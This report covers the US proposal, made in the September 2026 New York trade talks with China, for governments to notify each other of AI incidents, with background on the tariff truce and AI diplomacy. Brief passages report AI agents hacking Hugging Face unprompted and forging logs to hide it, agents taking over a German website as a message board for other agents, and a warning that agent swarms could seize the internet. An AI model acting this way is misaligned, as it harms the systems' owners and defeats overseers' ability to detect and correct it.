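# The US Proposal for AI Incident Notification in the September 2026 Trade Talks with China in New York

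## The US–China trade talks before New York, 2025 to summer 2026

On 20 September 2026, after talks with a Chinese delegation in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for artificial intelligence (AI). Under it, each government would tell the other about AI incidents that could affect national security. The term "AI incident" usually means an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm, but the two governments have published no shared definition. ABC News reported in *Bessent* (2026) that Bessent called the two countries the world's first and second AI powers. A serious incident in one could quickly become a problem for the other.

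Bessent and his Chinese counterpart had been meeting since May 2025, at first to stop a tariff war. Most of what they discussed in New York stemmed from agreements they had reached in earlier rounds.

### The negotiators

Bessent leads the talks for the United States. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, joins him. Greer's office negotiates trade agreements and runs the investigations that can lead to new tariffs. In Executive Order 14358, *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates Consistent With the Economic and Trade Arrangement* (2025), President Donald Trump told both men to report on whether China was keeping its promises. He also let them and the secretaries of commerce and homeland security use his emergency powers to carry out the deal, but he kept the power to decide whether to change the tariffs if China fell short.

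China's lead negotiator is He Lifeng, a vice premier of the State Council (China's cabinet) and a member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau, according to MOFCOM, China's Ministry of Commerce. He Lifeng outranks the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, who was in his delegation at the London round, according to Fortune (2025). Li Chenggang, a more junior official, is a vice minister of commerce and China's international trade representative, and has briefed reporters for the Chinese side after the talks. None of these five officials runs an AI agency or a defence ministry.

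### The tariff war of 2025

Tariffs between the two countries climbed past 100% in about ten weeks. Trump began in February 2025 with a 10% tariff on Chinese goods, citing the flow of fentanyl into the United States. In April he added a "reciprocal" tariff, which his administration based on trade deficits, and China matched each increase. Trump imposed both tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president economic powers in a declared national emergency. The World Economic Forum's *US-China Trade Policy Timeline 2025* lists the main steps.

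| Date in 2025 | US tariffs on Chinese goods | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Fentanyl tariff of 10% | Tariffs on selected US goods |
| 4 March | Fentanyl tariff rises to 20% | Tariffs on US farm products |
| 2–4 April | Reciprocal tariff of 34%, on top of the 20% | 34% on US goods, and controls on rare-earth exports |
| 8–9 April | Reciprocal tariff rises to 84% | 84% |
| By 12 April | Reciprocal tariff at 125% | 125% |
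| 12 May | Reciprocal tariff falls to 10% | 10% |

The two sides agreed to the May tariff cut at a meeting in Geneva. Each cancelled the part of its tariff above 34%. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each kept 10 of the remaining 34 percentage points in force and suspended the other 24 for 90 days. Those 24 suspended points are the core of the tariff truce. The 20% fentanyl tariff did not change.

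### The consultation mechanism and its rounds

The Geneva statement also set up a standing series of talks on "economic and trade relations". Chinese officials call the series the economic and trade consultation mechanism, and there have been eight rounds. The statement names He Lifeng as the representative for China and Bessent and Greer for the United States. They can meet in either country or in a third one, and lower-level officials can consult on particular issues.

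1. **Geneva, May 2025.** The two sides suspended most of their new tariffs for 90 days and created the mechanism.
2. **London, 9–10 June 2025.** They agreed a framework for getting the Geneva deal back on track after a month of disputes. Both eased newly imposed measures and made limited concessions on rare-earth exports and educational exchanges, according to the World Economic Forum (2025).
3. **Stockholm, 28–29 July 2025.** They prolonged the suspension by 90 days from 12 August, as the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) records.
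4. **Madrid, September 2025.** They reached a framework on the future of the video app TikTok in the United States.
5. **Kuala Lumpur, 25–26 October 2025.** They reached what Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called "basic consensuses" in *China, U.S. reach basic consensuses on arrangements to address respective trade concerns* (2025). These became a one-year deal.
6. **Paris, March 2026.** They settled little in public, but agreed to study a new body to promote trade and investment, according to a Xinhua report carried by ANTARA, Indonesia's news agency.
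7. **South Korea, 13 May 2026.** They prepared the trade results of the Trump–Xi summit that opened in Beijing the next day.
8. **New York, 20 September 2026.** They discussed AI alongside tariffs and the new trade body.

The numbering of the rounds comes from MOFCOM, whose spokesman called the New York talks the eighth round and the first to include a dialogue on AI, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The count fits He Lifeng's remark in Paris that there had been five rounds the year before.

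The Madrid talks are the closest thing to a precedent for the AI proposal, because there the mechanism took on a technology dispute that was only partly about trade. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of China's internet regulator, joined Li Chenggang at the press briefing. He described a possible solution in which another company would handle TikTok's US user data and content security, with a licence for the app's algorithm, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold candid, constructive talks on trade, TikTok* (2025). Li complained at the same briefing that Washington had overstretched the idea of national security to sanction Chinese companies. The AI proposal that Bessent brought to the same forum a year later included national security in its definition.

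### The Kuala Lumpur arrangement

The truce came close to collapse in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September the United States announced its Affiliates Rule. The US "entity list" names foreign organisations that face restrictions on buying American technology, and the rule extended those restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths. Trump then threatened a further 100% tariff.

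The Kuala Lumpur round produced a deal that Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Trump's executive order calls it the Kuala Lumpur Joint Arrangement; others often name it after Busan. The United States cut the fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10% from 10 November 2025, kept the 24 points of reciprocal tariff suspended for another year, and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. China suspended its October controls and its retaliatory tariffs on US farm goods. It also promised to buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the overall US tariff on Chinese exports, including older duties, fell from 57% to 47%.

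### Rare earths

Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are China's strongest source of leverage in these talks, and Beijing used it twice in 2025. China accounted for 61% of the world's mined supply of the key rare earths in 2024 and 91% of refining, according to International Energy Agency figures in S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026).

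The first set of controls, issued on 4 April, covered several heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exporters needed a licence to ship either. Shipments fell sharply, and several car production lines in the United States and Europe shut down. Exports recovered in June and July, but European suppliers kept complaining about unpredictable licensing for the rest of the year.

The second set, of 9 October, went much further. It added five more elements, along with equipment and raw materials for the industry. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would also have needed Beijing's approval to export certain goods made outside China if they contained even traces of Chinese rare earths. The rule covered magnets and the materials that chipmakers use to lay down thin films, so it would have directly affected semiconductors and AI hardware.

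China suspended the second set on 7 November 2025. The suspension covered six announcements, most of them about rare earths, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on Oct. 9* (2025). The White House wrote that China would issue general licences amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023", but MOFCOM promised only to suspend the October measures for a year and to "study and refine specific plans". MOFCOM's account proved more accurate, because China had announced no change to the April licensing rules, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, and they stayed in force throughout the truce.

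The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, as AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported. Trump's order suspended the extra tariffs until 12:01 a.m. Eastern time that day, and Xinhua gave the same date for the end of China's suspension of its rare-earth controls. China's pause on restrictions covering gallium, germanium and antimony, three other metals used in electronics, lasted longer, until 27 November. The two governments later moved the main deadline to 10 January 2027.

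### The Beijing summit and its two readouts

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. The ruling voided both the reciprocal and the fentanyl tariffs, including those that the truce had suspended, according to the Atlantic Council's *Trump Tariff Tracker*. Trump replaced them with a 10% surcharge on imports from nearly every country, under a law that limited it to 150 days. His administration also opened investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. The truce survived as a political bargain, but China now wanted a promise that the replacement tariffs would not exceed the Kuala Lumpur level.

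Trump went to Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. The main new idea on trade was a Board of Trade, through which the two governments would manage trade in goods that neither treats as sensitive. There would also be a Board of Investment. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, thought the boards might be the most important result of the summit, because a standing body could settle disputes quietly without a meeting of presidents each time.

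The two governments' accounts differed on the rest. A readout is a government's own short account of a meeting. Governments issue separate readouts when they have not agreed on a common text, and each tends to include what its public will like and leave out what it conceded or still disputes. The Geneva and Stockholm talks had ended in joint statements. After Beijing, MOFCOM published its own account on 16 May, and the White House published one a day later.

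The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Chinese purchases of 200 Boeing aircraft and, in addition to the soybeans, at least $17 billion of farm goods a year through 2028. According to the fact sheet, China also agreed to address US concerns about rare earth shortages. It does not mention tariffs, as Roy noted in *U.S. says China to buy $17 billion of agricultural goods annually* (2026). MOFCOM reported an agreement in principle on equivalent tariff cuts, to be worked out through the Board of Trade, and a US guarantee of aircraft engines and parts. It omitted the number of aircraft, the $17 billion and rare earths, and neither text mentions AI.

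MOFCOM's first account did not mention rare earths, but four days later, on 20 May, the ministry acknowledged that the two sides had discussed them in depth, according to Zhang (2026), in *China, US Make Progress on Tariffs, Agricultural Trade, Other Key Issues*. A subject's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that it did not come up. China committed only to reviewing licence applications for lawful civilian uses, so the licensing system would stay. The ministry also confirmed the 200 aircraft and said the tariff cuts would cover at least $30 billion of goods on each side, as Xinhua reported in *China's commerce ministry elaborates on outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade consultations* (2026). On 2025 trade levels, $30 billion is 28.3% of US exports to China but only 9.7% of Chinese exports to the United States, according to *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, an analysis by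 CSIS, a Washington research institute.

The summit did not settle whether the truce would outlast November. MOFCOM said both sides were willing to extend it. Bessent told Reuters on 19 May that the United States was "not in a rush", according to China Briefing, a business advisory publication. He said in the same interview that he believed China would accept a return to the old tariff rates as long as they went no higher.

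The first test of that understanding came on 24 July, the day the temporary surcharge ran out, when Greer's office put a 12.5% tariff on Chinese goods on the ground that China had failed to ban imports made with forced labour. The net increase was 2.5 points, which brought the average US tariff on Chinese goods to 27.2%, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy-tracking service. China had indicated that it would tolerate replacement tariffs totalling up to 20%, the sum of the two 10% tariffs that the court had struck down. The new tariff was 7.5 points below that limit, and a second US investigation, into excess manufacturing capacity, was still open. In a video call with Bessent that month, He Lifeng raised concerns about recent US trade curbs.

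## How AI came onto the trade agenda, May to 19 September 2026

The first official US–China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a year before the trade talks opened in the same city. They followed from an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at their San Francisco summit. The two sides exchanged views on AI's risks and its global governance, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They announced no agreement.

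In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only that decision and created no body to follow it up, but many observers read it as a sign that the AI dialogue could extend to military questions. The dialogue did not extend to them, and its planned second round never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in early 2025.

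### AI at the Beijing summit

AI returned to official talks at the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. The trade readouts omitted it, but officials on both sides spoke about it separately. Bessent was the first, telling CNBC on 14 May that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking." He said the two governments would set up a "protocol" on best practices to stop non-state actors from obtaining the most powerful models.

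Bessent tied the offer to American strength. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and said this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. He also said that he did not want to stifle innovation. In another interview, he talked about putting "U.S. values" into AI practice and then taking the result to the rest of the world.

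The emphasis on non-state actors made the subject easier for both governments. According to Fudan University's analysis, it moved the discussion away from their own military and intelligence rivalry and towards a threat they could both oppose. Analysts worried, for example, that a criminal or terrorist group could use an advanced model to disrupt the global financial system, a risk of obvious interest to a finance minister.

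Trump was less specific than Bessent, saying on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The ministry did not use Bessent's word "protocol", and a dialogue is a smaller commitment because it only requires the two sides to meet. Neither government published an agenda.

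### A summer of accusations

Over the next three months Bessent talked more about competition than about guardrails. In June he said the biggest risk to America from AI was that China would get ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In July he threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to get similar abilities at a lower cost. "We have the ability to sanction them," he said (Semafor, 2026, *US could sanction top Chinese AI models*). By then the press was reporting that AI talks would take place in September.

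The US government made the charge of distillation shortly before each of the year's two summits, in April before Trump's trip to Beijing and again in early September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies. US officials said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). MOFCOM replied that the claims were groundless, that many AI companies use distillation, and that Washington wanted to monopolize the industry.

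Meanwhile, AI systems caused incidents of the kind the two governments might need to report to each other. In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to try to hide the attack. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, and nobody had told these agents to attack. OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed the details in late August. Reuters then reported that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board for other agents. In that case, an American company's system had caused trouble in another country without anyone intending it.

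### The reports of 4 and 6 September

Bessent raised AI again at the start of September, at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in Asheville, North Carolina. He said the United States and China were the top two AI powers "by a lot" and ought to put up guardrails and keep in close communication, but he did not say what the guardrails would be. His talks on AI with the Chinese delegation there were limited because He Lifeng, Beijing's designated official for the subject, did not attend. The Indian news agency IANS reported these remarks in *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails*, published by Prokerala.

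More detail came from anonymous sources. Two people briefed on the plans told Reuters on 4 September that Bessent would lead a dialogue on AI safety in the middle of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. One of them listed what Washington wanted to talk about:

- cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI;
- a proposal that American and Chinese AI laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks;
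- the prospect of a Chinese model as capable of hacking as Mythos, a model made by the US company Anthropic;
- the alleged distillation of American models.

On 6 September Nikkei Asia, a Japanese-owned news magazine, reported that the United States would raise AI at the leaders' summit on 24 September, with AI-directed cyberattacks as its top concern. Beijing hoped to use the same meeting to reopen discussion of the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) summarised the Nikkei story and credited the idea of laboratories sharing information to Reuters. A later article on the same site, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), credited that idea to Nikkei, along with a plan to raise the misuse of AI agents. Under the reported plan, laboratories would share the information, whereas the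 proposal Bessent made two weeks later gave that job to governments.

Reuters had described talks devoted exclusively to AI, which would have been the first of Trump's second term. A White House official denied the story, saying "There is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September." Both were partly right, because Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, but as one item in a round of trade talks.

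The Chinese government would not confirm the story either, though it did not deny it. At the Foreign Ministry's press conference on 7 September, a reporter from the French news agency AFP asked whether the talks would take place and what China expected from them. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that "China and the U.S. maintain communication on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026*, 2026).

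### The argument over slowing down

A public argument over the pace of AI development began the following weekend. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay calling on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they agreed.

Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, large groups of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet if researchers did not agree to slow down. He thought a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, because China has by far the most advanced AI of any autocratic country. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's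 AI development* (2026).

These two requests are hard to combine. An American lead might give US companies room to slow down without being overtaken, but Chinese officials have little reason to join a slowdown that preserves that lead. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's side to the Associated Press, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington restricts China's access to computing power. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

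Trump rejected a slowdown on Sunday 13 September, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He argued that slowing down would help China catch up, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Chinese media reported that he also described a "sick" conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China. On Monday he called the executives' requests for regulation a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president, which it had "in spades".

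Trump's argument works best against a slowdown by the United States alone. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at three to six months in 2025, and in 2026 the Commerce Department judged that one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. If those figures are right, a six-month pause could use up most of the lead. Amodei, however, was asking for a slowdown that China would join. The disagreement there is over whether China would agree to one and keep to it, which Trump's reported remarks did not address.

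Bessent's later proposal did not depend on the answer, because two governments can warn each other about AI accidents while both develop AI as fast as they can. Incident notification was therefore one of the few safety measures available to an administration that had ruled out slowing down.

### Beijing's answers of 14 and 15 September

China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei on Monday 14 September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes him in English as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. In English this sounds like a dismissal of the dangers of AI. The US news site Axios described the statement as pushing back against the companies' calls to slow down.

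Guo's complaint appears narrower in the Chinese text. The Xinhua report by 吴 and 曹 (2026), *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, includes the question Guo was answering, which mentioned Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger US national security. The phrase Xinhua translated as "fear-mongering" more literally means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Guo was probably objecting mainly to the description of China as a threat, and he did not comment on whether AI companies should slow down.

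The next day, Bloomberg asked Guo how China assessed risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. He replied that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He said China takes the risks of AI very seriously, and that Chinese authorities had published version 3.0 of their AI safety governance framework the day before, with an updated classification of risks. The Chinese news site 观察者网 published his full answer in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). The head of China's Ministry of State Security, its main intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

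Beijing's stated view of the dangers was therefore closer to Amodei's than the exchange of 14 September suggested, but it differed on who should deal with them. Guo wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and said that a few countries or companies acting alone could hardly produce an effective solution. That position makes it awkward for China to accept a private arrangement between two governments but does not rule one out, and China had agreed in May to talk to the United States directly.

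### "Shared risks" and two kinds of model

Bessent set out the American position on 16 September, four days before the talks. "We are open to discussions on avoiding shared risks," he said in a statement to Axios (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He began by saying that the United States remained the leader in AI. He also wanted to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems", presumably meaning a split into separate American and Chinese technologies. He did not explain how this aim fitted with chip controls or with his July threat of sanctions.

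Bessent expected the discussions to cover "both open and closed weight models". A model's weights are the numbers set during training that are needed to run it. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and give customers access through their own service, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and modify it on their own computers.

Whether a model is open-weight or closed-weight affects what a government could know about an incident. The developer of a closed-weight model can watch how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can no longer do either, and cannot take the model back. Talks limited to closed-weight models would also have left out much of China's AI industry. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in August that China was winning the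 race in open-weight models.

Open weights are difficult to reconcile with the aim Bessent stated in May of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, because anyone can download an open model. In July, the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to technology from some of its top laboratories, which would have gone some way towards that aim. But on 15 September, Bessent told Congress that the United States needed more open models of its own to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

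American and Chinese security specialists outside government had already proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, together with limits on AI in nuclear systems and human control over major cyberattacks. They were worried about mistaken retaliation. The Straits Times explained in its preview of the summit that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, or launched a military cyber operation by itself, the targeted government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported on 18 September that specialists from the two countries had been meeting at think tanks and universities to discuss the dangers of AI. Bessent's proposal resembled the hotline idea, but no official has said that it was based on it.

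### Why the Treasury led

The Treasury was an unusual choice to run talks on AI safety, but a senior administration official told Axios that it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and Greer "are the point guys on China".

The same reasoning helps to explain why Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, led high-profile discussions on AI at the G20 summit in North Carolina in early September. There the United States was trying to persuade a large group of governments to regulate AI lightly, whereas the China talks meant dealing with one rival, through a vice premier whom Bessent had been meeting for 16 months. Axios's sources did not say why Lutnick had the G20 role, or whether anyone had considered him for the China talks.

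China's choice of He Lifeng for the AI talks also suggested that they would be handled through the trade channel. Reuters had reported that Beijing might instead pick Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors and sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body. Talks led by Ding would probably have needed a separate forum, whereas He Lifeng already had one with Bessent in the consultation mechanism.

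Bessent had also taken on AI work in Washington. Sacks left his White House post for an advisory council in March 2026. According to Fudan University's analysis, this was partly why Bessent became the main American voice on AI at the Beijing summit, and the trade teams on both sides had been dealing with AI before the leaders met. In the spring, Bessent helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the administration that had begun with the Pentagon. People familiar with his role told Axios that AI companies and critical infrastructure operators trusted him.

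The arrangement affected chips because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, not Bessent's Treasury, writes the export controls that Beijing most wanted to reopen. The Treasury does run financial sanctions, which Bessent had threatened over distillation.

Sources told Curi and Caputo to expect several hours of meetings in New York on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues. They said the agenda was flexible and there might be lower-level talks on the Monday. On 19 September, the day before the delegations met, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two governments had signed nothing on AI guardrails since Trump and Xi discussed them in May.

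## The meeting of 20 September 2026 and what the United States proposed

The eighth round of the trade talks took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. The two delegations arrived at about 10:30 and went in through separate side doors. They took a short break at midday and continued into the evening. At 19:52 Bessent was briefing reporters on the talks, and the Chinese officials left in small groups at close to 20:00. These times come from *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) by Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet that had a reporter at the building.

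Caixin named Li Chenggang, the trade negotiator, and Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, among the officials who left with He Lifeng. China had brought an internet regulator to the TikTok talks in Madrid, but it is unclear whether this delegation included an AI specialist.

The delegations spent more than nine hours in the building, including the break, and neither government has said how much of that time was about AI. Lower-ranking officials continued the talks into Monday 21 September, according to Stanciuc, but it is not clear whether they discussed AI.

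Some sources date the meeting 20 September and others 21 September, because Beijing was 12 hours ahead of New York. In Beijing, it was 22:30 on Sunday when the delegations went in and 07:52 on Monday when Bessent spoke to reporters. News outlets elsewhere in Asia also dated their stories Monday. For example, the Jakarta Post published the Reuters report on the proposal, *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026), at 08:23 on 21 September, which was 21:23 on Sunday in New York. The Monday session adds to the confusion, but Bessent announced the proposal on Sunday, New York time.

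The two governments met at JPMorgan's headquarters because world leaders were about to gather in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and security for the event would soon close much of midtown Manhattan. The bank lent the space and took no part in the talks, Stanciuc reported.

### The remarks in the lobby

Bessent and Greer spoke to reporters together in the building's lobby. No full transcript appears to be public, so the record consists of the sentences journalists quoted. The longest quotations on AI are in an Associated Press report by Matt Sedensky, which ABC News carried that evening. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes a few more of Bessent's phrases and links to a post on X by another reporter, Steve Kopack.

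According to Mueller, Bessent called the day a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI". He said the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing", meaning the May summit, and had discussed setting up a formal US–China dialogue on AI.

In comments to reporters about the proposal, he said the United States wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to the Associated Press. He compared AI to other activities that cross borders and said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

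Greer spoke mostly about trade. His one reported remark on the AI talks was that US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda.

Very little of the proposal has been reported in Bessent's own words. "Notification mechanism" is a direct quotation, but the statement that it would cover AI incidents that could affect national security is the Associated Press's paraphrase. Other reporters paraphrased him differently, and some of the differences matter.

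### The parts of the proposal

Each government would have a duty to notify the other. Stanciuc wrote that Bessent presented the idea as a way of communicating and not as anything like a treaty. That description suggests a political understanding, which either side could drop without breaking a legal obligation.

Which incidents would count is less clear, because the reports describe them differently. According to the Associated Press, an incident would qualify if it "could affect" national security. Stanciuc, who drew on Reuters, described incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. The News International's *US-China AI talks* (2026) refers to "critical" incidents. The Associated Press wording is by far the broadest because it includes events that have not yet done any damage.

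The choice of wording could affect whether the United States would have reported an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI-based agents. A government could reasonably say that agents capable of such an attack might threaten national security, in which case the United States would have had something to report under the Associated Press wording. Under the stricter wording, it could have said the attack was a break-in at a private company and reported nothing.

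It is also unclear whose national security Bessent had in mind. If an American AI system got into a Chinese power company's network, China would be in danger, and a warning from Washington would be valuable. If a Chinese system damaged a Chinese network and went no further, Beijing would reveal a domestic weakness to a rival by reporting it. All the published wordings could cover both cases, but governments would be far more willing to report the first than the second.

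Some press coverage also blurred "safety" and "security". Reuters wrote of "AI safety notifications" in its headline, and Caixin used the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*), which can mean either. In English the two words refer to different kinds of events. An AI system that gives hospital patients the wrong doses is a safety problem but would rarely affect national security. A government's own cyberattack with AI is a national security matter, but no government would send its target a notice about it. Bessent's phrase "common threats" suggests that he meant events neither government wants, such as accidents and attacks by criminals or terrorists. This would fit his emphasis on non-state actors in May, although he is not on record as defining the term.

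His stated purpose, more transparency, is modest. Under the proposal as he described it, neither country would have to stop developing anything, submit a model for testing or let inspectors in. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wanted the summit to do much more. According to The News International, he called on Trump and Xi to ban AI that repeatedly improves itself and to agree on safeguards against the use of AI for biological or nuclear weapons. Such a ban had little chance, because Trump had rejected even a voluntary slowdown a week earlier.

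Transparency is also a different aim from preventing an accidental war, the main concern of the security specialists who had proposed a hotline. A hotline is useful only if someone answers at once, whereas two governments could become more transparent by exchanging a written report every few months. Bessent's reported words fit either arrangement, or something in between.

The proposal was next to go to Trump and Xi, who were due to meet at the White House on Thursday 24 September. Caixin reported in its headline that the summit would be asked to consider the mechanism. Bessent therefore did not need a final answer from He Lifeng on Sunday, and he did not announce one.

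The formal dialogue that Mueller mentioned was a separate idea. It would consist of meetings, whereas the notification mechanism would operate between meetings, whenever something went wrong. The two sides agreed to talk about AI again, but according to Stanciuc they set no date, place or format. The News International reported that later sessions might cover the weaponization of AI, principles for AI safety, the protection of critical infrastructure and the prevention of cyberattacks.

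### What the officials left open

Bessent's public description was enough to convey the idea but not enough to operate it. At least six practical questions had no public answer on 20 September:

- How serious must an incident be? Neither government gave a threshold, such as a level of financial damage, a number of deaths or a list of systems whose failure would always count. Each would have to judge for itself, and a government embarrassed by an incident has a reason to judge it minor.
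- How soon must the notice arrive? A suspected attack on a nuclear command network might leave only minutes to react, whereas the details of the Hugging Face attack took weeks to come out. A deadline suited to one of these cases would be useless or needlessly strict in the other.
- Who sends the notice, and who receives it? A finance minister and a vice premier are unlikely to be the first to hear of a cyberattack. Neither side named an office or an official.
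- What must the notice contain? It could be one line saying that something had happened. It could also identify the model and the weakness that let the incident occur, which would help the other government protect itself but would also tell a rival how to cause the same damage.
- Must the other government respond? Bessent's reported remarks cover the sending of a warning. They do not cover whether the recipient would have to acknowledge it, investigate, or help to stop an incident that had spread to its own territory.
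- Are AI companies under any duty? Companies run most advanced AI systems and will often know about an incident before any government does. A government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it, and with open-weight models even the developer may not know.

The last of these gaps is probably the most serious, because the others matter only once a government knows about an incident. A notification mechanism would have made no difference to the German website that OpenAI agents took over unless OpenAI, or someone else who had noticed, had first told the US government.

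These are gaps in what the officials told reporters, and the Americans may have given the Chinese delegation more detail in private. A short briefing at the end of a long day was a poor setting for explaining reporting rules, and with the summit four days away, Bessent had reason not to publish terms that Trump and Xi had yet to discuss. But the summit does not fully account for the missing details, because as late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the link or what would follow an alert.

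### Two mistakes in the early coverage

Some outlets credited the proposal to both countries. Fortune ran the Associated Press report (Sedensky, 2026) under the headline *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, although Sedensky attributes the proposal to the United States alone in the first sentence. ABC News had run the same text under a headline that named only the United States. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti went a little further, reporting that Bessent said the two countries planned to set up a hotline (*Бессент*, 2026).

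RIA Novosti dated Bessent's statement to Monday. It may have meant a new remark on Monday morning or the Sunday briefing, which took place at 02:52 on Monday Moscow time. Either way, Sedensky and Caixin's reporter, who covered the talks in New York, both attributed the proposal to the American side, and Reuters named Bessent in its headline.

A joint proposal would have committed China to the idea before the summit, but Beijing had made no such commitment. Li Chenggang confirmed that the two sides had talked about AI, but Chinese officials did not describe the mechanism or say whether they accepted it, and Xinhua's account did not mention it.

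The notification mechanism was still only a US proposal, and the other mistake was to treat it as already agreed. The mistake is easy to make because the two sides did agree that day to keep talking about AI, and Bessent and Greer announced that the Board of Trade was ready to start work. When Greer said, "Today those notions have become reality," he was talking about the Board of Trade.

### Did it set a precedent?

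George Chen, chair of the digital practice at the consultancy The Asia Group, gave the most favourable assessment of the day in written comments to the Associated Press. He thought the two sides' agreement to continue their dialogue was significant. He called the notification mechanism "the initial outcome" of the talks and said it "sets a precedent that other countries may follow", ABC News reported.

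His point about the dialogue holds up fairly well. The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, never led to a second round, so a promise to meet again had some value. But this kind of promise had failed before, and this one did not include a date.

The claim about a precedent was premature, because China had not accepted the mechanism as of 20 September. Other countries also had no text, definition of an incident or procedure to copy, so a government that wanted to follow the example would have had to work out nearly all the details itself.

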